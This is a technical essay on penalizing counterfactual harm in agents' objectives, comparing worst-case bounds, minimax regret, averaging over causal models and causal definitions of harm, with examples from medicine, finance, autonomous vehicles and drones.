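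A partial repair, also derived here, is to count the future in each step's utility. Suppose G(s) is the expected total reward from following the default from state s onwards. A step's harm then depends on how R(a, s, s′) + G(s′) compares with the corresponding sum under the default. If a blood test after the first month reveals which patients will do badly, the drug's harm in that month is 0.5, and the agent refuses the drug when λ is above 1.

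This change restores a version of the ratio guarantee. Along any course of states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, with rewards R₀, R₁ and so on,

Σ [Rₜ + G(sₜ₊₁) − G(sₜ)] = Σ Rₜ − G(s₀),

because every G between the first and the last appears once with each sign, and the last is zero. The expected value of the right side is the policy's gain over following the default throughout. The expected value of each term on the left is that step's benefit minus its harm. If the policy's gain is at least λ times the sum of the upper harm bounds, the summed benefits are therefore at least 1 + λ times the summed harms in every compatible model.

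The guarantee covers only the harm that each new state reveals. Without the blood test, G(s′) would be the same for every treated patient after the first month, and the penalty would again fail to account for the drug's harm. The repair also does not help with Alice's monthly returns, because one month's return cannot be used to predict the next.

### Whether the default starts now or at the beginning

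Both versions of the equation restart the default from the patient's current state. The alternative is to assume that the agent followed the default from the start, which can lead to a very different judgment of harm. Suppose an agent saves a patient who would have died under the default, and a year later considers a risky operation on her. The operation can harm her relative to the default restarted from her current state, but no result can harm her relative to the default followed from the start, because she would already be dead.

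Restarting the default has the opposite fault, because it ignores harm the agent has already done. If the agent's drug has disabled a patient, leaving her disabled then counts as harmless, and repairing the damage counts as an ordinary benefit with a weight of 1. If the default runs from the start, the repair also reduces a harm, so each unit of it has a weight of 1 + λ.

Side-effect penalties also depend on the choice of baseline. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) warns that a poor baseline can create bad incentives. One is offsetting, where the agent undoes the effects of its own work to return to the baseline. A harm penalty gives no reason to undo an improvement, since it counts only losses. But another warning in the paper also applies to harm penalties. If the baseline is to do nothing from the current state, the agent is not penalized for damage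 that doing nothing would also have caused. For example, a driver who does nothing in a moving car may crash, so following the road would be a better default. The paper notes that such defaults are hard to define without reference to the task.

Vaskov, Schwarting and Baker (2024), in *Do No Harm*, also restart the default at each state the agent visits, but they compare the whole future under the agent's policy with the whole future under the default. Their default is a safe policy, such as braking. They measure harm by how far the agent's worst future violation of a safety limit exceeds the default's, and they require this harm to be zero. An agent that starts when a crash is inevitable is therefore not penalized for the crash unless it does worse than the default. They use the largest violation over time instead of a sum, so small violations don't accumulate.

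In simulations of a rover on a road with uncertain friction and a tractor-trailer that had to park, this constraint led to safer policies than existing methods. Vaskov and colleagues did not need bounds because they could read the random terms from their simulator and run the default policy with the same ones, whereas a doctor cannot rerun a patient's year under a default policy.

### Learning with an assumed correlation

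Li, Wu and Shi (2026), in *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, learn a policy from past records without a simulator. They penalize the harm rate, the probability that a person does worse at a given step than under a reference action. The adjusted reward is

outcome − β × harm rate,

where β plays the part of λ but puts a price on each case of harm, whatever its size. Their method first estimates the harm rate for every record and subtracts the penalty from the recorded outcome. It then applies fitted Q-iteration, a standard method that estimates long-run values by repeated regression. Any other learning method for past records could take its place.

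In the motivating example, four patients each receive surgery or medication at two steps. Surgery at both steps gives the highest total outcome, 30, but at each step it leaves half of the patients worse off than medication would, so the average harm rate is 1/2. Surgery at the first step and medication at the second gives a total of 29 and an average harm rate of 1/4. The second surgery adds a quarter of a point per patient but harms half of them, so the agent drops it if β is above 0.5.

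Records do not show which patients surgery harmed, so Li and colleagues assume a correlation ρ between each patient's two outcomes. If the outcomes are normally distributed, the harm rate is Φ(−D/s), where D is the mean gain and s is the standard deviation of the gain. The value of s depends on ρ, as in the earlier normal formula. Li and colleagues acknowledge that data cannot identify ρ and recommend varying it over a plausible range.

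In their simulations they set ρ to 1. The results for a linear process were:

| β | Discounted outcome | Average loss from harm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no penalty) | 2.304 | 0.126 |
| 0.1 | 2.264 | 0.070 |
| 0.3 | 2.060 | 0.047 |
| 0.5 | 1.712 | 0.043 |
| 0.9 | 0.981 | 0.043 |

A small penalty reduced harm by 44% and the outcome by less than 2%. Raising β from 0.5 to 0.9 did not reduce harm further, and the outcome fell below the 1.548 that random actions achieved. In a nonlinear process, β = 0.9 reduced harm by 64% and the outcome by 11%.

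The linear process also shows the problem with judging harm one step at a time. Its random noise is the same under both actions, so in any state the treatment makes either everybody or nobody worse off at that step. Apart from estimation errors, an agent without a penalty would choose the treatment when it does immediate harm only because it leads to better states later. At least some of the harm that the penalty removes is therefore a short-term loss that the same person would have recovered.

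The second test used data on 8,916 synthetic HIV patients over 60 months, with four possible drug combinations. The policy without a penalty had an estimated outcome of 6.063 and a harm rate of 26.8%, while the treatments in the data had 3.345 and 38.3%. The penalized policies gave:

| β | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5.324, harm 12.2% | 5.317, harm 12.6% | 5.701, harm 13.0% |
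| 5 | 5.112, harm 8.1% | 5.085, harm 10.9% | 5.246, harm 11.3% |
| 7 | 5.095, harm 6.5% | 4.901, harm 6.5% | 5.066, harm 7.7% |

These figures are weak evidence, even though they look robust to the choice of ρ. The reported harm rate of the policy without a penalty is 26.8% at every ρ, although the formula for that rate depends on ρ. The comparison therefore seems to show how ρ changes the learned policy, not how much harm a given policy might be doing.

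It is also not a worst-case analysis, since it includes no negative correlation, and even ρ = −1 would not give the largest possible harm rate. For Alice's $10 trade, the formula gives a harm rate of 0% at ρ = 1, 47% at ρ = 0 and 48% at ρ = −1, but the upper limit is 96%. The bell curves of her returns with and without the trade share 96% of their area, so a model compatible with both curves can make her return very slightly lower in almost 96% of cases and put the whole gain in the rest.

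The size of the harm is easier to bound. A supplement to the paper replaces the harm rate with the expected loss, using the same normal formula derived earlier. Setting ρ to −1 in that formula gives the upper harm bound H⁺ for normal outcomes, so a designer could make the agent assume the worst-case harm at each step by changing only that parameter.

### Bounding what would have happened next

Another line of work assumes no correlation and considers many causal models at once. In *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes*, Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2025) take a past course of events, such as a patient's stay in intensive care, and ask which actions would have led to a better result. The answer depends on counterfactual transition probabilities, meaning how likely the process would have been to move from state u to state v under action c, given that it actually moved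 from s to s′ under action a.

One could search over all compatible models by listing every function that assigns a next state to each pair of state and action. With 10 states and 4 actions there are 10⁴⁰ such functions. Lally and colleagues prove that the search reduces to short formulas. Write p for P(s′ | a, s), the probability of the observed move, and q for P(v | c, u), the ordinary probability of the imagined one. Unless the imagined state and action are the observed ones, the counterfactual probability lies between

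max(0, (q − (1 − p)) / p) and min(1, q / p).

These are the Fréchet bounds divided by the probability of what happened, as in the earlier formula for harm after the outcome is known. If a patient dies on treatment 2, the bounds allow any probability from 0 to 1 that the patient would have lived untreated.

Intervals that wide give little information, so the paper's main results add two assumptions. Counterfactual stability means that a different outcome would have occurred only if changing the action had made it more likely relative to the observed one. Counterfactual monotonicity means that, in the imagined case, the observed outcome is no less likely than it ordinarily is, and outcomes that could have occurred but did not are no more likely than they ordinarily are. In a small example with three states, the two assumptions narrow two intervals from 0–1 to exact values of 0.4 and 0.6.

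Lally and colleagues choose a policy by working backwards from the last step. For each action in each state, they find the probabilities within the intervals that give the lowest expected reward, and then take the action whose lowest value is highest. They compared the resulting policies with policies based on the Gumbel-max model, a widely used single causal model. Across 100 observed courses in each environment, the average worst-case value of Lally's policies was higher in all five environments, for example 346 against 304 in a predictable grid world and −81 against −230 in a less predictable one. The probability intervals in these two grids had average widths of 0.08 and 0.55 with both assumptions, and 0.10 and 0.65 without them. These averages exclude transitions with an upper bound of zero. Stability produces such bounds when it applies, so the averages may understate the effect of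 the assumptions.

Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2026), in *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties*, add sampling error. They estimate a confidence interval for each transition probability and bound the counterfactuals over every process within those intervals and every causal model compatible with it. They then look for the fewest changes of action that would have guaranteed a given result. For one fixed policy in the predictable grid world, the average bounds on its counterfactual value were:

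| Simulated courses used to estimate the transitions | Lower bound | Upper bound | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 183 | 398 | 215 |
| 100,000 | 228 | 392 | 164 |
| 1,000,000 | 241 | 389 | 148 |
| Transitions known exactly | 249 | 387 | 138 |

More data removes the sampling error, but a width of 138 remains even when the transitions are known exactly.

### What a worst-case harm penalty would need

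The methods in both papers maximize reward in the worst counterfactual case. Neither method measures how much one person loses compared with a default, and neither paper uses its bounds for a harm penalty. Doing so would require three changes.

The designer would first have to drop the two assumptions. Survival is less likely without treatment than with treatment 2, so stability implies that a patient who died on treatment 2 would also have died untreated. With two outcomes and a treatment that raises survival, stability amounts to the "no harm" assumption, and the penalty would be zero. An appendix to the 2025 paper gives the formulas without the assumptions.

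The second change concerns averaging. In the grid world, the policy's true expected value is 333, and every compatible model gives this figure as the average over observed courses. The lower bound is only 249 because the method chooses the worst model separately for each course, which is right for explaining one course but too pessimistic for an expected harm. In the earlier example of remaining years of life, the worst possibility for each patient observed under the action is that she would have lived 6 years under the default. Assuming this for every patient gives an average loss of 1.8 years, but only a fifth of patients live 6 years under the default, and the sharp bound is 1.4 years.

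Finally, the penalty should cover the whole course. For a short list of candidate policies, a designer can treat each policy as a single action and apply the integral formula to the distribution of total reward. Suppose a patient has a 50% chance of a symptom-free month untreated and an 80% chance treated, independently from month to month. Two months of treatment add 0.6 symptom-free months on average. Three ways of bounding the harm give:

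| Method | Upper harm bound | λ* |
|---|---|---|
| Add the two monthly bounds | 0.40 | 1.5 |
| Use the distributions of two-month totals | 0.29 | 2.1 |
| Also assume that each month's hidden factors are independent | 0.20 | 3.0 |

The last row follows the usual causal version of a Markov decision process, in which every step has its own background term. This version assumes that no hidden trait links how a patient would fare untreated in one month to how she responds to treatment in another. Trials of whole courses of treatment cannot rule out such a trait.

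When there are too many policies to list, the designer would need a larger process that tracks the actual state, the state the default would have led to, and the difference in total reward so far. At each step, the designer would find the worst case by choosing how to couple the two next states. With 1,000 states, there are a million pairs, even before counting the possible reward differences. The couplings chosen for different pairs might also be inconsistent with any single causal model, as in the three-way reform of treatments A, B and C, and the bound would then be too high. Choosing actions is also difficult because the agent never observes the state the default would have led to.

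## Whether to penalize the worst case at all

A designer who has worked out the harm interval can penalize its midpoint, its lower end or an average over causal models instead of its upper end. The designer can also choose a penalty that trials can measure exactly, or a definition of harm that does not depend on what would have happened otherwise.

### Minimax regret and the midpoint of the interval

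The regret of a choice is the amount by which the best available option would have beaten it. Under the minimax regret rule, an agent picks the option whose largest regret over all compatible models is smallest. Suppose the options are one action and the default. In a model where the action's expected harm is h, its harm-penalized objective exceeds the default's by D − λ × h. The agent would most regret acting if the harm were at its upper bound, and would most regret keeping the default if the harm were at its lower bound:

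- largest regret from acting: λ × H⁺ − D
- largest regret from keeping the default: D − λ × H⁻

(A negative figure means that the choice is right in every model, so its regret is zero.) The agent acts if its largest regret from acting is no greater than its largest regret from keeping the default, which rearranges to

D ≥ λ × (H⁺ + H⁻) / 2.

The break-even weight λ* is therefore the gain divided by the midpoint of the interval. For any action that raises a success rate, the lower bound is zero, so the midpoint is half the upper bound. For these actions, a regret-minimizing agent with harm weight λ behaves like a worst-case agent with weight λ/2.

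Corollary 3.3 of Ben-Michael and colleagues gives this result for two outcomes when the gain weight is 1, the loss weight is 1 + λ and treatment has no cost. Among patients whose success rate the treatment raises, the agent treats those with p1 ≥ (1 + λ/2) × p0 if p0 + p1 is below 1, and those with 1 − p1 ≤ (1 − p0) / (1 + λ/2) otherwise. These are the worst-case conditions with λ/2 in place of λ.

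Their framework minimizes a policy's worst shortfall from a reference policy, so choosing between the upper and lower harm bounds amounts to choosing the reference. The decision depends on the upper bound if the reference is to treat nobody, on the lower bound if it is to treat everybody, and on their midpoint if it is the policy of someone who knows the true model.

The worst-case objective is cautious because of its reference point, and scoring harm differently can remove that caution. Suppose that instead of penalizing the agent by λ for each patient it kills, the designer rewards it by λ for each patient it leaves untreated whom the treatment would have killed. The difference between treating and not treating is still D − λ × h in every causal model. But treatment 1 or 2 now scores 0.8 in every model, while not treating scores 0.5 in its worst case, where the treatment would have killed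 nobody. The agent therefore treats at every λ. A regret-minimizing agent makes the same choice under both schemes, because regret depends only on differences within a model. Koch and Imai make the general point for choices between two actions that a term that does not depend on the decision can change a minimax choice, but not a minimax regret choice.

This is the best argument for minimax regret. Ben-Michael and colleagues also constructed an example in its favour, with a single patient characteristic. The worst-case rule left many patients untreated who should have been treated under the true objective, while the regret rule's cutoffs were close to the right ones. How well each rule does in such an example depends on where in the interval the true harm lies.

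A designer may still want the default as the reference point, because measuring from it guarantees a benefit of at least 1 + λ times the harm in every compatible model. The midpoint rule guarantees only 1 + λ/2 times the harm, since D ≥ λ × (H⁺ + H⁻)/2 implies D ≥ (λ/2) × H⁺.

Another weakness of minimax regret is that adding a third option can change the agent's choice between the first two. If treatment 1 is the only alternative to no treatment, the regret-minimizing agent gives it up to λ = 3. Now add treatment 2, which has the same survival figures. The largest regret from giving treatment 1 is now 0.2λ, in a model where treatment 1 does a harm of 0.2 and treatment 2 does none. The largest regret from treating nobody is still 0.3, so the agent treats only up to λ = 1.5. At λ = 2, it would give treatment 1 if that were the only treatment, but it treats nobody when treatment 2 is also available.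 A worst-case agent cannot behave like this, because an action's worst-case score depends only on that action and the default.

These results assume that the agent may not randomize. Cui (2021), in *Individualized Decision-Making Under Partial Identification*, proposed a randomized rule for minimizing the largest regret, and Ben-Michael and colleagues note that randomizing can lower regret but not the worst shortfall from treating everybody or nobody. The calculation is simple for one action and the default. If the agent treats with probability q, its largest regrets are q × (λ × H⁺ − D) and (1 − q) × (D − λ × H⁻). The larger of the two is smallest when they are equal, which gives

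q = (D − λ × H⁻) / (λ × (H⁺ − H⁻)).

At λ = 2, q is 0.75 for either treatment, and the largest regret falls from 0.1 to 0.075. When the lower bound is zero, q is the worst-case λ* divided by λ, so the agent still treats some patients no matter how large λ becomes.

A larger trial does not remove the need to randomize. *Optimal Decision Rules Under Partial Identification* (2021) shows that the minimax regret rule randomizes when the interval is wide relative to the sampling noise, and more data reduces only the noise. A hospital might welcome random assignment because it produces new evidence. It would be harder to explain to the one patient in four who goes untreated, especially as the new evidence cannot narrow the interval that made the rule randomize. *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* (2023) shows that a rule that randomizes less can sometimes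 do better on a refined measure of regret. It also proves that, in its setting, no rule does at least as well as another in every possible state and better in some, so the designer cannot narrow the choice by discarding dominated rules.

### Mixing the two ends, or averaging over models

Under the Hurwicz criterion, a designer gives the best case a weight α and the worst case a weight 1 − α, so the harm in the objective is α × H⁻ + (1 − α) × H⁺. Cui observes that minimax regret without randomizing is the Hurwicz criterion with α = 1/2, which agrees with the midpoint result above.

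α is appealing because it separates how bad harm is from how cautious to be when its size is unknown, which the worst-case objective combines. But it makes a difference only for actions whose lower bound on harm is positive. When the lower bound is zero, only the product λ × (1 − α) matters, so a smaller λ would have the same effect. For example, an agent with λ = 2 and α = 0 and an agent with λ = 4 and α = 1/2 both refuse treatments 1 and 2. Treatment 3, which saves everyone but causes a disability, has a gain of 0.3 and a known harm of 0.1, so the agent with λ = 2 accepts it and the agent with λ = 4 refuses.

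Another option is to give each compatible model a probability and penalize the average harm. If all values of the shift φ in the earlier table are equally likely, the average harm of treatment 2 is 0.1. The harm is also 0.1 if a patient's outcomes with and without treatment are assumed to be independent. The table shows λ* under these rules for three of the earlier examples. In the last example, the action is to switch from the one-in-six game of Russian roulette to the one-in-seven game.

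| Harm that enters the objective | Treatment 1 or 2 | Alice's $10 trade | Safer roulette game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper bound (worst case) | 1.5 | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| Midpoint (minimax regret) | 3 | 0.27 | 0.33 |
| Harm if outcomes are independent | 3 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| Lower bound (best case) | no limit | no limit | no limit |

At λ = 1, every rule except the best-case rule rejects both the free $10 and the safer game. Moving to the middle of the interval doubles λ*, which is far too little for the agent to accept a small improvement.

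Averaging the harm can make the trade acceptable if the designer knows something about the mechanism. Suppose Alice's assistant is 99% sure that the trade only adds $10 to her return, and assumes the worst in the remaining 1%. The average harm is 0.01 × $74.89, or about 75 cents, and λ* is 13.4, a hundred times the worst-case figure. The worst-case agent ignores any knowledge short of certainty, and I think this is the most serious practical complaint against it.

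The reply is that trials can never correct the 99%, so an assistant that starts out overconfident stays overconfident. A regulator who wants to check the assistant's decisions also has to know and accept the probabilities it started with.

### Penalties that trials can measure exactly

A designer can avoid the interval by using only penalties whose expected value can be determined from trials. Koch and Imai prove that trials identify the difference in expected loss between every pair of policies if and only if the loss is additive. An additive loss is a sum of terms that each depend on the action and a single potential outcome, plus, optionally, a term that depends on all the potential outcomes together but not on the action.

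The harm penalty fails this test. With survival as the utility, treating a patient instead of leaving her untreated changes the harm-penalized objective by these amounts:

| | Lives treated | Dies treated |
|---|---|---|
| Lives untreated | 0 | −(1 + λ) |
| Dies untreated | 1 | 0 |

If the loss is additive, each cell is the sum of a number for its row and a number for its column, so the two diagonals have the same total. Here one diagonal adds up to 0 and the other to −λ, so the loss is additive only when λ = 0. Koch and Imai likewise find that a general "do no harm" loss is additive only if killing a patient and failing to save one carry equal weight.

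An additive penalty could replace the worst-case penalty. One option is to penalize every death on the treatment, which gives an expected penalty of λ × (1 − p1). Another is to penalize treating anyone who would have lived untreated, which gives λ × p0. Both are at least λ times the true harm. The smaller one equals the worst-case penalty, λ × min(p0, 1 − p1), so with two outcomes a worst-case agent already uses whichever substitute is less severe.

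A designer who commits to one of these substitutes gives up that flexibility. If 10% of patients survive untreated and 85% survive with treatment, penalizing every death on the treatment gives a λ* of 5, compared with 7.5 for the worst-case objective. The designer also gives up the original idea, because the first substitute treats a death from the disease as if the drug had caused it, and the second treats an unnecessary prescription as if it were fatal. Koch and Imai show that with only two actions, an additive loss amounts to an ordinary loss on actual outcomes.

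With three or more actions, additive losses can express penalties that no ordinary loss can reproduce. In Koch and Imai's example, a judge can release an arrestee, impose supervision or order detention. An additive loss can penalize detaining someone who would have committed no crime under supervision. But it cannot include an extra penalty for releasing someone who commits a crime that supervision would have prevented, because that penalty depends on two potential outcomes at once.

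### The case against counterfactual harm

Some statisticians think harm should not be measured counterfactually at all. Koch and colleagues quote Dawid and Senn, who call the approach "dangerously misguided", and Sarvet and Stensrud, who object that there is no direct evidence that groups such as "patients whom only the drug would kill" exist. Sarvet and Stensrud add that basing regulations on such groups forces people to accept a metaphysics that nobody can verify. Sawant and Stensrud describe an alternative they call interventionist harm, under which a treatment is harmful if it lowers expected utility relative to standard care. Trials can determine this without assuming anything about how one person's potential outcomes are related.

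Mueller and Pearl rely on examples to defend counterfactuals, such as their drug that harms men but not women even though the trial results for the two groups are nearly identical. Koch and Imai use the same example to argue that comparing averages would miss an ethical problem. The critics answer that the relevant facts can be stated in terms of interventions, with a patient's own choice as a covariate.

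The critics seem to be right about that example, since maximizing expected utility on the full data gives the best policy. The two-treatment example is harder for them. Survival is the same on both drugs, so interventionist harm cannot explain why a doctor who knew the mechanisms would prefer the drug that kills nobody. Critics have to say that this preference is a mistake, or that it is about something else, such as blame.

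The objection is weaker against the worst-case objective than against the objective it replaces. A worst-case agent uses only the outcome distributions that trials measure. Someone who doesn't believe in potential outcomes could still adopt its two-outcome rule as a standard of evidence, requiring a new treatment to multiply the success rate or divide the failure rate by 1 + λ. But they would have no reason to choose that standard over another.

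### Three tuberculosis treatments that run in a circle

Sawant and Stensrud also have an argument that does not depend on metaphysics. It extends their hypothetical example of latent tuberculosis with a weaker antibiotic. The utilities run from 1 for death to 6 for a cure without side effects:

| | Outcomes and utilities | Average utility | Upper harm bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 1/6 die (1), 5/6 stay latent (4) | 3.5 | 0 |
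| Strong antibiotics | 1/2 highly resistant infection (2), 1/2 cured with side effects (5) | 3.5 | 1 |
| Weak antibiotics | 5/6 less resistant infection (3), 1/6 cured without side effects (6) | 3.5 | 0.83 |

Under any coupling, at least half of patients do better on strong antibiotics than untreated, and at least half do better on weak antibiotics than on strong ones, but at least two thirds do better untreated than on weak antibiotics. A doctor who always switches when at least as many patients gain as lose could go from no treatment to strong antibiotics, then to weak ones, then back to no treatment.

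A fixed default rules out this circle, just as it rules out the earlier one among treatments A, B and C. If the default is no treatment, weak antibiotics cause a loss of 1 when a patient goes from the latent infection to the less resistant infection. This can happen to at most 5/6 of patients, so the upper bound on expected loss is 0.83. For strong antibiotics, the bound is still 1. The scores are therefore 3.5 for no treatment, 3.5 − 0.83λ for weak antibiotics and 3.5 − λ for strong antibiotics. For any positive λ, no treatment ranks first, weak antibiotics second and strong antibiotics third.

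Koch and colleagues similarly attribute the circle to the doctor making three separate pairwise comparisons, each with its own baseline. If the doctor instead gives each treatment one score based on all the potential outcomes, the ranking is always transitive. They concede that such a score can make the choice between two options depend on a third. With a fixed default, this can happen only if the third option is the default itself.

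Even if the default moves, so that the agent's last choice becomes the new standard of care, the agent cannot return to an earlier option through a series of switches. It switches only if the gain exceeds λ times the upper harm bound, so every switch raises expected utility. Nobody could therefore drain its money by charging a fee for each switch.

But the agent can get stuck with an inferior option. Suppose λ = 1 and three treatments have survival rates of 50%, 65% and 80%. A hospital that uses the 50% treatment switches to the 80% one, because the gain of 0.3 exceeds the bound of 0.2. A hospital that uses the 65% treatment would gain only 0.15, so it doesn't switch and ends up with a worse treatment than the hospital that started at 50%.

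The tuberculosis example also shows how much depends on the utilities. Sawant and Stensrud point out that expected utility can rank the three treatments in any order, depending on the utilities chosen, even with death always lowest and a full cure always highest. On one of their scales, the outcomes from worst to best are worth 0, 3, 4, 5, 9 and 10. Strong antibiotics then have a gain of 1.83 and an upper harm bound of 1, so a worst-case agent prescribes them for λ up to 1.83 instead of never prescribing them.

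### What the axioms of rational choice allow

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent maximizes expected utility if and only if its preferences satisfy four axioms. The agent can compare any two options (completeness). If it prefers p to q and q to r, it prefers p to r (transitivity). Small enough changes in probability do not reverse a strict preference (continuity). Finally, if it prefers p to q, it also prefers a lottery between p and any third option r to the same lottery with q in place of p (independence).

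Koch and colleagues prove that counterfactual utilities satisfy all four of these axioms if the objects of preference include what would have happened as well as what did. Critics had charged that such utilities violate the axioms. Ordinary utility requires a further axiom, that differences in counterfactual outcomes never matter. Whether to accept that axiom is an ethical question, and Koch and colleagues say that answering it isn't a statistician's job.

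Their theorem supports the harm-penalized objective when the causal model is known, but it does not extend to the worst-case objective, which violates independence. For example, a drug that has no effect on anyone has an upper harm bound of zero both in a ward where everybody survives and in a ward where everybody dies, so the agent is indifferent to the drug in each. If the two wards are mixed half and half and the patients can't be told apart, survival is 50% with or without the drug, but the upper bound is 0.5 and the agent refuses the drug at any positive λ. Someone who finds independence compelling should average over models instead. The worst-case objective satisfies only the weaker conditions of Gilboa and Schmeidler, which permit a dislike of unknown probabilities.

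### Harm that comes from chance

Gelman and Mikhaeil (2024), in *Russian roulette*, accept that a designer may want to weigh harm more heavily than benefit, but object to how potential outcomes enter the calculation. They blame the preference for the deadlier roulette game on the assumption that each player already has a fixed outcome under each game. The spin of the cylinder decides who dies, so no player is fixed in advance as the one the safer gun would kill.

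They contrast the roulette example with a snakebite. The current antidote fails in the one patient in six who has a certain genetic condition, and a new antidote fails in the one in seven who has a different, unrelated condition. The probabilities are the same, but here switching antidotes kills the people who have only the second condition. Gelman and Mikhaeil therefore propose averaging over chance within each person before applying the extra weight for harm. Switching is then right in the roulette example, because every player's survival probability rises from 5/6 to 6/7.

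Suppose a person survives with probability q0 under the default and q1 under the action, and the harm to her is max(0, q0 − q1). If these probabilities are the same for everybody, average harm is max(0, p0 − p1), the lower harm bound. If they are all 0 or 1, average harm can be anything in the usual harm interval. Trials do not measure how much of the variation in outcomes is due to chance, so an agent that allows for every possibility still has to use the upper bound. The designer can use the lower bound only if they know that all the variation is due to chance, as it is with a spinning cylinder.

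Koch and colleagues raise two objections. First, the proposal requires inserting probabilities into a formula written for outcomes of 0 and 1, and formulas that agree on 0 and 1 can disagree in between. One version scores the switch to the safer game at +1/84 and another at −1/21. Second, they show that for a choice between two actions, under mild conditions, some utility without counterfactuals would give the same recommendation, so the special weight for harm is unnecessary. Giving up fixed outcomes is also not enough by itself. *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered* (2025), which seeks a compromise between Pearl and Dawid, drops the assumption that everything is predetermined but treats the outcomes of the two guns as independent, so the probability of surviving the first gun and dying by the second is still 5/42.

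The weight for harm can affect the agent's choice when groups of people respond differently to a treatment. A designer could penalize only the harm that trials establish within recognizable groups, which is the lower harm bound with covariates. If the trial recorded allergies, treatment 2 has a harm of 0.1 on this measure and treatment 1 has none, so the agent prefers treatment 1. This is the strongest argument for using the lower end of the interval.

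The drawback of judging a product by the lower bound on harm is that it discourages the developer from recording more about patients, since more data can only raise that bound. The worst-case objective encourages recording more, because it uses the upper bound, which more data can only lower.

### Harm as causing a bad outcome

A different objection is that counterfactual harm misses some clear cases of harm. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) describes a military drone that bombs a refugee camp by mistake. Rebels nearby were about to kill all the refugees anyway. The refugees would have been no better off without the bomb, so its counterfactual harm is zero, yet the drone surely harmed them.

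On their definition, an event harms a person if two conditions hold. Her outcome must be worse than a default utility, a level she could reasonably expect, and the event, rather than some alternative, must have caused that outcome rather than a better one. Their test for causation lets us hold some other facts fixed. In the drone case, the rebels did not kill the refugees. If we hold that fixed and remove the bomb, the refugees live, so the bomb caused their deaths.

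They add a stricter notion of harm for cases where the alternative would have been worse. An autonomous car swerves into a fence to avoid a stationary car and slightly injures its driver, Bob, who would have been badly injured without the swerve. If the only options were to swerve or do nothing, the swerve harms Bob but does not strictly harm him. Bob says he could have steered clear if the car had alerted him. If he is right and alerting him counts as an option, the swerve strictly harmed him.

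Because the default here is a level of utility rather than an action, the earlier doctor who followed the guidelines counts as harming the allergic patient without any change of default. Richens and colleagues can handle cases like the drone by counting only the harm that flows along selected causal paths, but Beckers and colleagues object that they give no rule for selecting the paths, so the modeller can choose paths that produce a preferred answer. The default utility arguably leaves the modeller just as free, but Beckers and colleagues regard that freedom as a strength there, since it shows the source of people's disagreements about harm.

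To penalize the worst case of this kind of harm, an agent needs an upper bound on it. The bound is easy to derive when survival is both the outcome and the default level. For any patient who dies on a treatment, the trials are compatible with a model in which the drug killed her before the disease could. In that model, if we remove the drug and hold fixed that the disease did not kill her, she lives. Every death on the treatment might therefore be harm, so the upper bound is the death rate on the treatment, 1 − p1.

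Leaving a patient untreated can cause harm too on this definition. By the same argument, with the drug's lethal effect held fixed at "absent", every death without treatment might be harm, and the bound is 1 − p0. An option with survival rate p then scores

p − λ × (1 − p) = (1 + λ) × p − λ,

which is highest for the option with the highest survival rate, whatever λ is. The worst case is easy to compute, but penalizing it adds nothing to maximizing survival.

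The causal definition becomes useful when there is evidence about how people died. In the two-treatment example, post-mortems would show that the disease caused all the deaths on treatment 1 and an allergic reaction caused all the deaths on treatment 2. Compared with no treatment, the harm is then 0 for treatment 1 and 0.2 for treatment 2, so the agent chooses treatment 1 at any positive λ. Survival rates alone could not distinguish the treatments. Half of the patients counted in the 0.2 would have died of the disease anyway, and the definition is meant to include them.

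The calculation is harder for an agent with a detailed model of its surroundings. Deciding whether one event harmed one person is at least as hard as deciding whether it caused the outcome. The causation problem is DP-complete, which makes it at least as hard as any problem in NP. Beckers and colleagues expect the relevant models to be small enough to check every possibility. A worst-case version would have to repeat that check for every model that fits both the trials and the evidence about mechanisms.
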